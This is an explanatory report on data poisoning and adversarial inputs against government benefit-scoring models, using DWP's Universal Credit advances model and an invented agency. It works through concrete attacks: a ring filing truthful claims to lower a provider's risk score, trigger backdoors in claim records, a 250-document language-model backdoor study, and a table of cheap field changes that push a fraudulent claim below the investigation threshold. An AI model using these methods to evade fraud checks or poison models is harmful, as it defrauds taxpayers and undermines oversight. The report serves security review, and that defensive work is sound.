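# Security Reviews for Data Poisoning and Adversarial Inputs Before Governments Deploy Machine-Learning Systems

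## How benefit systems use machine learning, and what a security check normally covers

Government agencies use machine learning to score benefit claims for fraud, to choose which people get help first, and to read the documents that claimants send in. A machine-learning program derives rules from past examples, while a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The result of machine learning is called a learned model. In this report, a benefit system is a government system that uses a learned model to help decide who receives a benefit, who keeps it, or whose claim an official investigates.

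Such models make ordinary mistakes, but they also have weaknesses that a hostile person can exploit. Someone who can influence the examples a model learns from can change what it learns, which is called data poisoning. Someone who can only submit a case to the finished model may still be able to shape that case so that the model gets it wrong. Security researchers call such a case an adversarial input. An adversarial security review tests a model and its data against deliberate attack, and is separate from tests of ordinary accuracy. The scope of such a review would have to depend on how a claim moves through the system.

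### From application to retraining

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, is a fairly well documented example. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover bills while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit, has used a model to flag suspicious advance requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The outline below follows DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025.

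The claimant first fills in an application, and the system turns the answers into features, which are separate facts, usually numbers or categories, that a model can process. In a typical benefit system, these might include declared rent, household size or the age of the bank account. DWP discloses only that its features come from the characteristics of the claim.

The model combines the features into a score, which for an advance is the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. The agency sets a threshold, and claims that reach it get extra attention. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest claimants. Advance requests that no fraud control flags can go through automatically.

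A DWP caseworker looks at the available information for each of the other requests and approves or declines it. The caseworker does not see the score or know that a model made the referral, because DWP mixes the high-risk requests with a control group. A claimant who is refused may ask for an advance again, and officials decide separately on the Universal Credit claim itself.

DWP then records the outcome, which can serve as a label, the answer ("fraudulent" or "legitimate") that the model has to predict for a past example. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past advance requests and retrains it when performance drops significantly or a fairness check finds disparities. The outcomes caseworkers record this year can therefore affect whom the model picks out next year. Because a label reflects only what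 an official concluded, a fraud that nobody noticed enters the data as a legitimate claim.

The model can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a legitimate claim that the model flags, and a false negative is an irregular claim that it lets through. DWP compares caseworkers' decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on the control group, and on that basis rates the model about three times as effective as random selection. The ratio alone does not reveal how many honest people the model flags. If caseworkers refused 5% of control requests and 15% of flagged ones, the model would be three times better than chance and 85% of the people it flagged would still have made an acceptable request. (These percentages are illustrative; DWP gives only the ratio.)

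DWP withholds the model's architecture, its datasets and how staff collect, clean and store the data, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. It also withholds the scale of use. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts this at almost a million claims a year. This secrecy makes it harder for fraudsters to guess the rule, but also for outsiders to find out where the training data came from.

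It is not entirely clear whether the model is still in use. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that a minister told MPs in October 2026 that DWP does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the model still running under the December 2025 arrangement, in which it sends a request for a check before payment to a caseworker and not to a fraud investigator, but does not confirm it.

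### Three kinds of system

The advances model belongs to the group that scores claims for error or fraud. DWP is now testing another, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for staff to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The input is mostly a row of structured facts, and the output is a number or a place in a queue.

Other models rank or select people for a service. They may use the same technique as fraud models, but their labels record need or the likely effect of help instead of wrongdoing. In Britain, for example, DWP uses a model to find child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early, though the model does not decide eligibility. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026) gives the department's estimate that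 this keeps a further 715 cases a month out of arrears. If a system did rank people for eligibility, a high score would help the claimant, so an attacker would try to raise the score rather than lower it as in a fraud system.

Benefit systems also use language and vision models to read payslips, tenancy agreements or medical letters, or to compare a claimant's face with the photograph on an identity document. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported that American states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that help scan food-stamp (SNAP) applications for likely mistakes before benefits go out. Depending on its design, such a system may read the documents themselves or only score the fields on the form. This matters for security because a claimant controls every word and pixel of a scanned letter, whereas a form limits them to a few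 dozen answers, many of which the agency can check against other records. An agency may also feed the information extracted by a document reader into a fraud model, which then inherits any extraction errors.

### An invented agency, and who bears its errors

The later arguments use a hypothetical example in which an agency holds records of 100,000 past claims. Officials found fraud or error in 5,000 of them and labelled those claims irregular. The agency trains a model on these records to estimate the risk that a new claim is irregular. It sends every claim with an estimated risk of 20% or more to an investigator, and once a year it retrains the model on the investigators' findings.

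Irregular claims make up 5% of the records, so a model that passed every claim would be right 95% of the time without catching any irregular ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to such a system. The agency has to count false positives and false negatives separately and decide how to trade one against the other.

The threshold contains that decision, whether or not anybody at the agency put it in those terms. Let *p* be the estimated probability that a claim is irregular, *L* the loss that an investigation prevents when the claim really is irregular, and *H* the harm and cost of investigating a claim that is in order. Investigation is worthwhile on average when

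*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

At the threshold the two sides are equal. With *p* = 0.2, 0.2*L* = 0.8*H*, so *L* = 4*H*, which means the agency is treating a missed irregular claim as four times as bad as a needless investigation. If the model's estimates are accurate, four out of five claimants who score exactly 20% have done nothing wrong. Because the agency chose that threshold, it investigates them even when the model is working correctly.

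Yearly retraining also carries a model's blind spots forward, because investigators see only the claims that the current model flags. A type of fraud that scores 10% produces no findings, so the next model learns nothing about it. An agency can reduce this problem by also checking some claims at random. DWP's control group could serve this purpose, though the department says it has one to guard against staff bias and to provide a baseline for judging the model.

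Taxpayers bear the cost of missed fraud. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP spent £311.2 billion on benefits and the State Pension in 2025-26 and overpaid an estimated £6.8 billion through fraud, £2.0 billion through claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion through officials' errors. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in December 2025, DWP cited a 2020 audit finding of around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million.

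A model should not be credited with preventing losses on that scale. The advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Several other DWP controls on advances account for most of the fall in fraud since 2020, and an attacker who defeated only the model would still have to get past them.

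False positives harm claimants, and the mildest harm is delay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, reports that a flagged request that staff go on to approve takes a median of one day longer than an automatic approval. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet caseworkers rejected flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. It also flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44 and was right about them less often. DWP decided to retrain the model as a result.

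Removing a sensitive feature does not necessarily fix this. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was satisfied after discussions with DWP that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. If so, the most likely explanation for the gap is that other features correlate with nationality.

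A full review of an existing claim is more intrusive than a day's delay. Only 21% of Universal Credit reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK. A wrongful refusal, or a debt that the claimant does not owe, is worse still. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* (2026), DWP incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance and pursued some of them for repayment, and finding everyone affected means going through 200,000 cases over about two years. Flawed official guidance caused those errors, and no model was involved. But an agency would use records like these as labels, and a model trained on them would have treated the carers' ordinary circumstances as signs of overpayment, even though no attacker had tampered with the data.

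### What system authorisation examines

Before a government information system goes into use, it usually needs system authorisation, a formal decision by a responsible official that it may operate at an accepted level of security risk. In the United States this is called an authorization to operate. Under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an instruction to federal agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget, federal AI systems still need this authorization, and agencies accept the risks of a particular use of AI through a separate process. One official can therefore approve the computer system while another approves the use of the model, and both may not have asked whether an outsider could manipulate what the model learns.

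The conventional review behind an authorisation concentrates on the IT systems. Reviewers check who can open claimants' files, who can change the software, and whether people who have left the agency still have working accounts. They also check that known flaws in operating systems and other software are patched promptly, that encryption makes stored records and network traffic unreadable without the key, and that logs let staff work out later who did what.

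These checks address real and frequent dangers. In late November 2026, DWP took the online portals for Universal Credit, the State Pension and a disability benefit offline as a precaution during a cyber attack. The prime minister described the attack as "AI-enabled", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The term refers to the attackers' tools, and nothing in his account suggests that they were targeting a machine-learning model. A conventional security review normally covers defences against this kind of intrusion.

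Ordinary security controls also protect machine-learning models. If only two engineers can alter the table of training data, and the system logs every alteration, an intruder will find it much harder to change labels unnoticed. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, builds on such controls in a draft control overlay for predictive AI. A control overlay adds to and adjusts a standard list of security controls to suit one kind of system. NIST assumes that an organisation already has a moderate level of ordinary protection, and adapts particular controls. For example, the rule that users should have only the access they need also applies to models and data pipelines. Other proposed controls include checks on submitted inputs, on the authenticity of components and on provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it since.

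Those proposals correspond to three places where a learned model can be attacked even when the system around it is secure. The most exposed is the submitted input. The invented agency invites anyone to send it a claim. A claimant who has worked out which answers keep the estimated risk at 19% needs no password or software flaw. The connection is encrypted, the log shows a normal application, and no investigator sees the claim.

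A model or component from a supplier is harder for the agency to inspect. Nevada, for example, buys its risk scoring for food-stamp decisions from the software company SAS (2026), which says the model will become more precise as it takes in more monthly data. Agencies that buy a model, or build their own system on an outside language model, depend on the supplier's care over data and code that their own staff may never see. A conventional review can confirm that the agency received the file the supplier sent, but comparing files cannot show whether somebody tampered with the model before it was sent.

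The invented agency's training data is open to attack because this year's claims, and the investigators' findings on them, become next year's examples. NIST's draft describes a similar case in recruitment, in which a model screens job applications from the public and the employer updates it after interviews and hires. At the agency, a group of claimants who file many applications, or an investigator who takes bribes to close cases as regular, can put false examples into the data. They would use only the access that the agency gave them, so an access review would find no improper permissions.

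## Data poisoning: changing a model through its training data

An attacker poisons a model by adding, changing or removing training records, without touching the model or its software. The altered data affects the model when the agency's engineers next train on it, and every step of that training works as designed.

### The attacker's calculation

Because training fits a model to its records as closely as possible, an attacker can start from the result they want and work back to the records that would produce it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, express this as two problems, one nested in the other. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker

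chooses *P* to maximise *G*(*T*, θₚ), where θₚ is the θ that minimises *E*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ).

Here *D* is the genuine training data, *P* is the set of records the attacker adds, θ is the model's settings, and *E* measures how badly a model with those settings fits the two sets combined. The agency solves the second part whenever it trains the model, because training searches for the θ that makes *E* smallest. The attacker works on the first part, where *G* is the attacker's gain on some set of cases *T*, for example the number of the attacker's own claims that score below 20%. Since the attacker controls *P* but cannot set θ directly, they must judge each candidate *P* by the model that training would produce from it.

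Jagielski and colleagues designed bad records by repeated trial. Their program adds a batch of bad records to the training data, trains a model, and measures the damage. It then shifts each bad record slightly in the direction that increases the damage and retrains, repeating until the damage levels off. An attacker who cannot see the agency's data can design the bad records using similar data from elsewhere. When the researchers tried this, the records usually harmed the real model about as much as records designed with full knowledge, although the attacker still had to know the features and the learning method.

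### Poisoning a claim record

In label flipping, an attacker changes the label on a training record and leaves the other fields as they were, or adds a copy of the record with the opposite label. For example, the record of a past claim for help with the cost of home care might hold the care provider's name, the weekly hours, the monthly amount and the label "irregular", which the attacker changes to "regular". A bribed investigator could change the label by closing the case without a finding.

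The effect depends on which records have flipped labels. An attacker who spreads them across the whole table makes the model worse for everybody, which researchers call indiscriminate poisoning. That would suit someone who wants to disrupt the agency, but a fraudster gains little from it. A subpopulation attack concentrates the changes on one group, such as all claims through one provider, so the model's results for that group change but its overall accuracy hardly does. The attacker may want the agency to pass the group's irregular claims, or to investigate honest members of the group.

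A backdoor ties a result to a pattern the attacker chooses, called the trigger. Suppose the attacker adds training records in which the care comes to 17 hours a week and the monthly amount ends in 37 pence, and labels them all regular, including those that otherwise look fraudulent. The model may learn that this combination means "regular". A fraudulent claim with the trigger would then get a low score, while claims without it would score as before. The attacker therefore has to manipulate both the training data and the later claim. A subpopulation attack requires only the first step, because it targets the group's ordinary claims.

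In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. This matters for benefit systems because claimants write the claims but officials write the labels. The attacker may still tamper with the rest of the record. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier backdoor that leaves the labels correct and inserts a trigger into the other fields. In the strictest version, nothing in the record is false, and the attacker influences only which records exist.

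### Four hundred truthful claims

Suppose that 100 of the invented agency's 100,000 past claims came through one care provider, and that officials found 40 of those 100 irregular. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model's estimate for a claim through this provider equals the provider's recorded rate of irregular claims. The estimate is then 40%, twice the threshold, so the agency investigates every new claim through this provider.

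A ring plans to send inflated claims through the provider. It first files 400 small, truthful claims. Because the group is above the threshold, investigators examine all 400 and correctly label them regular. When the agency retrains, the group has 500 claims on record, of which 40, or 8%, are irregular. The agency stops investigating the group, and the ring starts to inflate its claims. The 400 records make up 0.4% of the training data.

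The ring has filed far more claims than it needed. Adding *n* truthful claims lowers the rate to 40/(100 + *n*), which falls below 20% once *n* reaches 101. An investigator could also bring the rate below 20% by flipping 21 labels, which would leave 19 irregular claims out of 100. Neither calculation involves the agency's other 99,900 records. An agency with a million records would be just as exposed, so the attacker's share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of the danger.

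The agency's headline figures would show little sign of the error. If the group files another 100 claims and 40 are irregular, the agency misses 40 of roughly 5,000 irregular claims a year. The error also persists because an agency that no longer investigates the provider makes no new findings against it.

This simplification makes the attack look easier for the ring than it would be, because a real model would probably also use the size of the claim. If the 400 new claims are small and the 40 irregular ones are large, the model could learn that large claims through this provider are still risky. To prevent that, the ring would have to make its truthful claims resemble the later false ones in every feature that matters, which would take more money and more real clients who actually need care.

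It is debatable whether this counts as poisoning. Every record is true, and 8% is the correct share of irregular claims among those the group filed. The model's estimate would stay accurate if the ring kept filing the same mixture of honest and inflated claims, but it becomes inaccurate because the ring stops filing honest ones. A provider that had dismissed a dishonest manager and taken on 400 honest clients would also leave exactly the same rows in the table, and the agency should lower that provider's score.

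A change to the training data is poisoning if its purpose is to change what the model learns. The ring's claims meet that test because the ring created them for this purpose. The claims mislead through their selection, which leads the model to expect more honest claims than the ring intends to send. The agency therefore cannot determine whether the data was poisoned by checking records one at a time, however carefully. Someone has to find out who arranged the claims and why.

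The closest experimental test, by Nassiri and colleagues, found no systematic drop in accuracy in any of the three models studied. The test covered tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables and which then read a set of labelled rows when making a prediction, and, for comparison, XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees. The attacker could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled rows of network traffic, and filled up to 20% of a 2,000-row set with the rows that most resembled the opposite class. On one dataset, XGBoost's accuracy went from 99.56% to 99.54%.

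That result offers limited reassurance. The researchers kept the two classes equal in size, whereas the ring's attack works by adding only regular claims. Nassiri and colleagues list class imbalance among the selection methods that still need testing. The models were also almost perfect at the task, so there were few borderline cases to change. For now, only arithmetic supports the 400-claim attack, and no experiment here has tested it on a realistic claims model.

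### From broad damage to damage in one group

Research before 2025 established that poisoning works on tables of ordinary records and that it can be selective. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They used three public datasets covering doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each and let the attacker control between 4% and 20% of the training data.

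In the worst case, the attack multiplied the model's mean squared error by about 156. With 8% of the warfarin training data poisoned, the predicted dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. The attacks had less effect on the loan data, which a linear model fitted poorly even before the poisoning.

Two features of the design limit what this means for a benefit agency. First, the attacker could enter a patient's features together with a false dose labeled as correct, whereas a claimant cannot enter the finding on their own claim. Second, 8% is a large share of the training data, and an attacker would have to add about 8,700 records to the invented agency's existing 100,000 to reach it.

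Two years later, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks aimed at single groups. One of their datasets, the census-income data, resembles benefit records, and the model trained on it predicts from a person's characteristics whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could only add records, and could not see the training data or the finished model. However, the attacker had similar data to practise on and, in the main experiments, knew the type of model.

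The attacker first divided people into groups, either by education, race and gender or with a program that grouped similar records, then added mislabeled records resembling members of one group. In the most vulnerable of the automatically formed groups, which had about 48 members, the error rate rose by 66.7 percentage points when the attacker added twice as many records as the group contained. (The paper's text gives 48 as the number of poisoned records, but its table gives 48 as the size of the group, which implies about 97 poisoned records.) The average rise across the five worst-hit groups was 36.7 points. In a smaller attack, which added one record per group member, the error rate among people outside the five worst-hit groups rose by only 1.4 points on average.

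These attacks can also make a model less fair. One reduced accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. An attack on a benefit model could raise false positives among one group of claimants, and the agency might easily mistake the result for ordinary bias. Designing a model to meet fairness requirements does not by itself protect it from poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues point to concurrent research by Solans and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues on attacks against such models.

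The same paper proves that no purely automatic defence can stop subpopulation attacks if the data consist of *k* groups that do not overlap and the learning method determines each group's result from that group's records alone. Under these assumptions, for any dataset of *n* records, some attack that adds at most *n*/*k* records will more likely than not change the model. If the invented agency's 100,000 claims fell into 1,000 equal groups, about 100 added records would be enough, because they could outweigh the 100 records already in a group.

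Both assumptions can fail. A learning method may use evidence from outside the group, and the experiments suggest that many do, since no group's accuracy fell to zero even when poisoned records outnumbered genuine ones two to one. The proof also leaves out human judgement, so the result is best read as a warning against relying on software alone. An agency that keeps a carefully checked set of cases covering the right groups might notice the damage, though it would need some idea of which groups to include.

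Some groups are much easier to target than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how many records an attacker would have to add to make a simple linear model misclassify at least half of a group. The best predictor was how much worse the model would fit the clean data if it got that group wrong. When the difference was small, the attack needed few added records. In artificial datasets whose two classes overlapped heavily, nearly all groups were vulnerable. Honest and fraudulent benefit claims probably overlap heavily too, which would make benefit models vulnerable, but this extrapolates from two-dimensional test data.

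### Backdoors and single records in tables

Most backdoor research has used images, where an attacker can hide a trigger in a few pixels. A claims table mixes numbers with categories such as type of tenancy, and a category cannot be shifted by a small amount. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, avoided this problem by converting each category into a number based on how common it is. They then calculated one set of changes that pushes almost any record towards the result the attacker wants. They applied these changes to a small share of the training records, gave those records the attacker's label, and converted the numbers back into categories.

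Poisoning 1% of the training data made the trigger work more than 90% of the time in most tests and left accuracy on ordinary records about the same. When the attackers targeted the rarer of the two income classes in census data, XGBoost put 98.5% of triggered records in that class. The attackers had designed the trigger on a different type of model, so they did not need to know which one the victim would use. On credit-card data, XGBoost classified 99.9% of triggered transactions as fraudulent. Results for the reverse attack, in which triggered transactions pass as legitimate, are harder to interpret because 99.8% of the transactions were legitimate to begin with.

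Tajalli and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the training data and can change labels. At a benefit agency, an insider or a supplier could have that access, but an ordinary claimant would not. At the invented agency, poisoning 1% of the training data would mean altering 1,000 records.

Two studies from November 2026 needed far fewer poisoned examples. Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor in two tabular foundation models by poisoning 10 of 2,000 rows. It worked 96% of the time in one model and almost always in the other. But their trigger set some features to ten standard deviations above the average, and a benefit agency's form might well reject such a value. XGBoost was unaffected only because the researchers trained it on clean data as a control, so they did not test whether it would resist poisoning.

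Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an attack that can work with one added row. The attacker knows which case they want the model to get wrong and adds a copy of it with the wrong label to the labelled rows. Across 30 public datasets, with at most 2,400 labelled rows each, one copy reversed 53% of previously correct predictions in one foundation model and 65% in another. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Results for other cases barely changed. Copies with the true label reversed only one correct prediction in the whole study, which shows that the false label causes the reversals.

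Older kinds of model can share this weakness with foundation models. When Alparslan trained several on the same altered rows, one false copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions in a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and 52% in CatBoost, a relative of XGBoost. It reversed only 1.8% in logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. But logistic regression was also the least accurate of the models when there was no attack, so an agency that chose it for its resistance would have to accept more errors in ordinary use.

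An insider at a benefit agency could exploit this by entering a copy of a claim that a relative is about to file and marking the copy as regular. If the agency trains its model once a year, the false record has to be in the table on the day of training, but a foundation model that reads the live case table uses it immediately. Alparslan points out that the attacker could delete the row after the decision, so a year-end inspection of the data might find nothing.

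### Why 250 documents is not the figure for a claims model

The best-known recent result comes from a large test of poisoning in language models' pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published it in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The poisoning was meant to make the models write normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

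About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release.

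The number 250 does not apply to a model that scores claims. A trigger phrase can be a string that appears nowhere else, so no clean document offsets the effect of the poisoned ones. The ring's truthful claims, however, have to outweigh its care provider's genuine history. If that history were 1,000 claims with 400 irregular, the ring would need more than 1,000 truthful claims instead of 101. Producing gibberish on cue is also a different task from lowering a score while everything else stays plausible. And an attacker can publish a web page freely, while adding a record to the claims table requires a claim and an official's finding.

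The finding applies more directly to benefit systems that read documents with a language model, where the agency inherits whatever its supplier's model learned from the web. As in the calculation with the 400 claims, a large quantity of unrelated clean data gives little protection.

### The same effect from other causes

A low score for the care provider does not prove that anyone attacked the system. Training data can mislead a model for several innocent reasons, and the resulting model may be the same as one trained on deliberately poisoned data.

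Suppose the agency finds that the provider's recorded rate of irregular claims has fallen from 40% to 8%. A faulty transfer between databases may have reset 32 of the 40 irregular labels to "regular", which is dirty data. If investigators had long been lenient with this provider and overlooked most of its irregular claims, the low rate would reflect historical bias, because the agency accurately copied labels that reflected how officials behaved. Or the provider may have come under honest management and its recent claims may be in order. This is drift, a change in the world that makes older data less relevant. In the fourth case, a ring filed 400 truthful claims.

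Attacks differ statistically from accidents because an attacker can choose which records to mislabel. If 400 wrong labels fell at random across the agency's 100,000 records, an average of 0.4 would fall on the provider's 100 claims, and the provider's rate would hardly change. An attacker needs only 21 wrong labels, because all of them can be placed on those claims. Standard methods for noisy data assume that errors are closer to random. Jagielski and colleagues found in 2018 that such methods were unreliable against deliberate poisoning. On one dataset, a well-known technique for reducing the influence of outliers left the model with more than three times the error of an undefended one.

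Dirty data and historical bias also need different remedies. An agency can repair dirty data by correcting the records and the process that damaged them. Correcting individual records achieves little against historical bias while officials keep deciding cases in the same way. For example, DWP wrongly recorded some carers as overpaid because the guidance its staff followed was wrong. To address historical bias, an agency has to change how it selects and judges cases, and it may need to investigate a random sample to find out what the old labels missed.

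The remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. This may be the worst response to poisoning, because the recent data include the attacker's records. DWP retrains its advances model when performance drops significantly, which is sensible if claimants' circumstances have changed. But if somebody has been feeding the system deliberately chosen cases, retraining would build those cases into the next version. The remedy for poisoning is to trace the suspect records to their source, cut off that source, and retrain the model without them.

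That remedy does harm if the provider really has reformed. Suppose only 5% of its new claims are irregular. An agency that suspected poisoning and deleted the 400 honest claims would return the provider's score to 40%. It would then investigate all the provider's clients, although 19 out of 20 had done nothing wrong.

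## Adversarial inputs: misleading a finished model, and how this differs from fraud and gaming

A claimant who cannot alter the agency's training data can still submit an adversarial input to the finished model, an attack researchers also call evasion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls this "model input manipulation" and lists it among seven classes of attack on machine learning, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

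### The cheapest change that crosses the threshold

NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified case that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but gets the result the attacker wants. For a benefit claim, cost is a more useful measure than distance. The attacker

chooses *x′* to minimise *c*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *s*(*x′*) < *t* and *x′* ∈ *A*(*x*).

Here *x* is the claim the attacker would otherwise have filed, *x′* is the version they file instead, and *c* is the money, time and risk the change involves. The model's score is *s* and the threshold is *t*, which is 20% at the invented agency. *A*(*x*) is the set of versions the attacker could submit that no form or routine check would reject. If the lowest possible *c* is more than the attacker stands to gain, the attack is not worth making. A single field that is easy and safe to change can therefore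 matter more than a dozen that are not.

Much of the research on such attacks has used photographs, where the distance between the original and the altered input is a reasonable substitute for how hard the change is to make. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and an attacker can change each one slightly and independently without a viewer noticing. A claim has far fewer fields, and an investigator can read all of them.

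Some of those fields, such as the date of birth, are fixed. Others depend on each other. If a claim gives 20 hours of care a week at £20 an hour, those two figures determine the monthly amount, and a form that recalculates it will reject any other number. The agency can also compare some fields with outside records, such as wages that an employer has reported to the tax authority. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, point out that credit scoring is also harder to mislead because the lender calculates extra features from the application, which the applicant may not know exist. Changing one visible field then changes hidden ones too, possibly in the wrong direction.

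### From 40% to 18% in two steps

Suppose the invented agency uses logistic regression, in which the weighted fields add up to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated risk. A risk of 40% corresponds to log-odds of −0.41, and the 20% threshold to −1.39. A claimant who scores 40% therefore has to lower the log-odds by slightly more than 0.98 to get below the threshold.

This claimant receives 12 hours of home care a week but bills the agency for 20. The table lists what they could do to the other facts on the claim. The weights and costs in it are invented.

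| Field | Possible change | Fall in log-odds | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | None | – | The agency matches it to the civil register |
| Monthly amount | None on its own | – | It must equal hours times hourly rate |
| Age of bank account | Use an account opened years ago | 0.5 | A few minutes, if the claimant has one |
| Way of applying | Telephone instead of website | 0.6 | About an hour on the phone |
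| Weekly hours billed | 18 instead of 20 | 0.4 | About £170 a month in lost payments |
| Savings | Leave out £4,000 | 0.9 | A bank check may expose the lie |

Switching to the older bank account brings the log-odds to −0.91, or a risk of 29%, which is still above the threshold. Applying by telephone as well brings them to −1.51, or 18%, and the agency no longer investigates. Leaving out the savings lowers the risk more than any other single change, but only to 21%, and the claimant could be prosecuted for it. The easiest way to avoid investigation is to change two fields that have no bearing on entitlement. They have weight in the model only because irregular claims in the past came more often from new accounts and through the website.

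The effects of the steps do not add up as simply in a model built from decision trees. Such a model might check only whether an account is at least 90 days old, so that waiting from day 30 to day 80 does nothing but waiting from day 89 to day 90 changes the score sharply. An attacker who knows the cutoff has an easier task than with logistic regression, but may waste a lot of effort without that knowledge.

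The difficulty of an attack therefore depends partly on how much the attacker knows. NIST separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker submits cases and observes the answers. A claimant at the invented agency learns only whether an investigator gets in touch, and each attempt requires a real claim, so learning this way is slow, though a group can share the work. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 press report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's loan approvals for several months, worked out the lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

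An attacker can also search for misleading inputs without querying the agency's system. They train a substitute model on similar data, find changes that fool it, and use those changes on the real one. Nassiri and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on network traffic and compared it with random changes of the same size. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake a model's general fragility for a successful attack.

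### Four ways to reach the same score

The agency cannot tell from a score of 18% how the claim got that score. This matters because the agency should prosecute only some of the people who lower their scores.

A claimant who has £4,000 more in savings than the rules allow and leaves the money off the form is making a false statement about something that decides entitlement. This would be fraud even if the agency used no model. The claimant may never have heard of the model, and in the example above, the lie would not even prevent an investigation.

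Another claimant hears that people with 20 hours of care get investigated more often, so she cuts her care to 18 hours and reports 18. Everything on the form is true, and the agency pays only for care she receives. This is gaming, which means changing one's real or reported circumstances to get a better score from a known or guessed rule. If she had changed only the report, she would also have made a false statement. She now goes without two hours of care she was entitled to because of a correlation in old claims.

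The claimant who bills for 20 hours and receives 12 commits fraud by misstating the hours. The older bank account and the telephone call are separate from that fraud. Both details are true, and neither would matter to an official deciding the claim by hand. Their only purpose is to keep the model from selecting the claim for a check of the hours, which makes them the adversarial input. They may break no law themselves, so the agency still has to prove the fraud by the usual means, after the model has failed to flag it.

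An honest claimant who followed the same advice about accounts and telephones would also score 18%, and that result would be right because an investigator would have found nothing. Changing these fields counts as an attack only if it produces a wrong result.

In the last case, an honest claimant notices that her form lists her bank account as opened this year, when she has had it for a decade. She rings the agency, and an official re-enters the claim as a telephone application with the correct date. Her score falls from 40% to 18% because the official changed the same two fields as the attacker did. An agency that treated a sudden fall in the score as evidence of manipulation would penalise her for correcting a mistake.

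Checking the two fields alone cannot distinguish the attacker from the woman who corrected her form. Someone has to establish whether the rest of the claim is true. The remedies also differ, because gaming and adversarial changes are reasons to reconsider how much weight the model gives a field, while a false statement about savings would remain a problem under any model.

### Strategic classification

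Economists and computer scientists have used games to model how people react to a scoring rule. In *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), the players are a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule for sorting cases. The Contestant learns something about the rule and may change their attributes before the Jury applies it, at a cost that depends on the change. They do so if the better result is worth more than the cost. The Jury succeeds when its decision is right for the Contestant's original attributes.

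The Jury should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate once people have reacted to it, rather than the one that best fits past data. Suppose every claimant at the invented agency can lower their log-odds by up to 1 for less than avoiding an investigation is worth to them. With the threshold at 20%, anyone whose original score is up to about 40% can get under it. The agency could respond by lowering the threshold by the same amount, to log-odds of −2.39, or about 8%. Then only claimants who started below 20% could get under it, as the agency originally intended.

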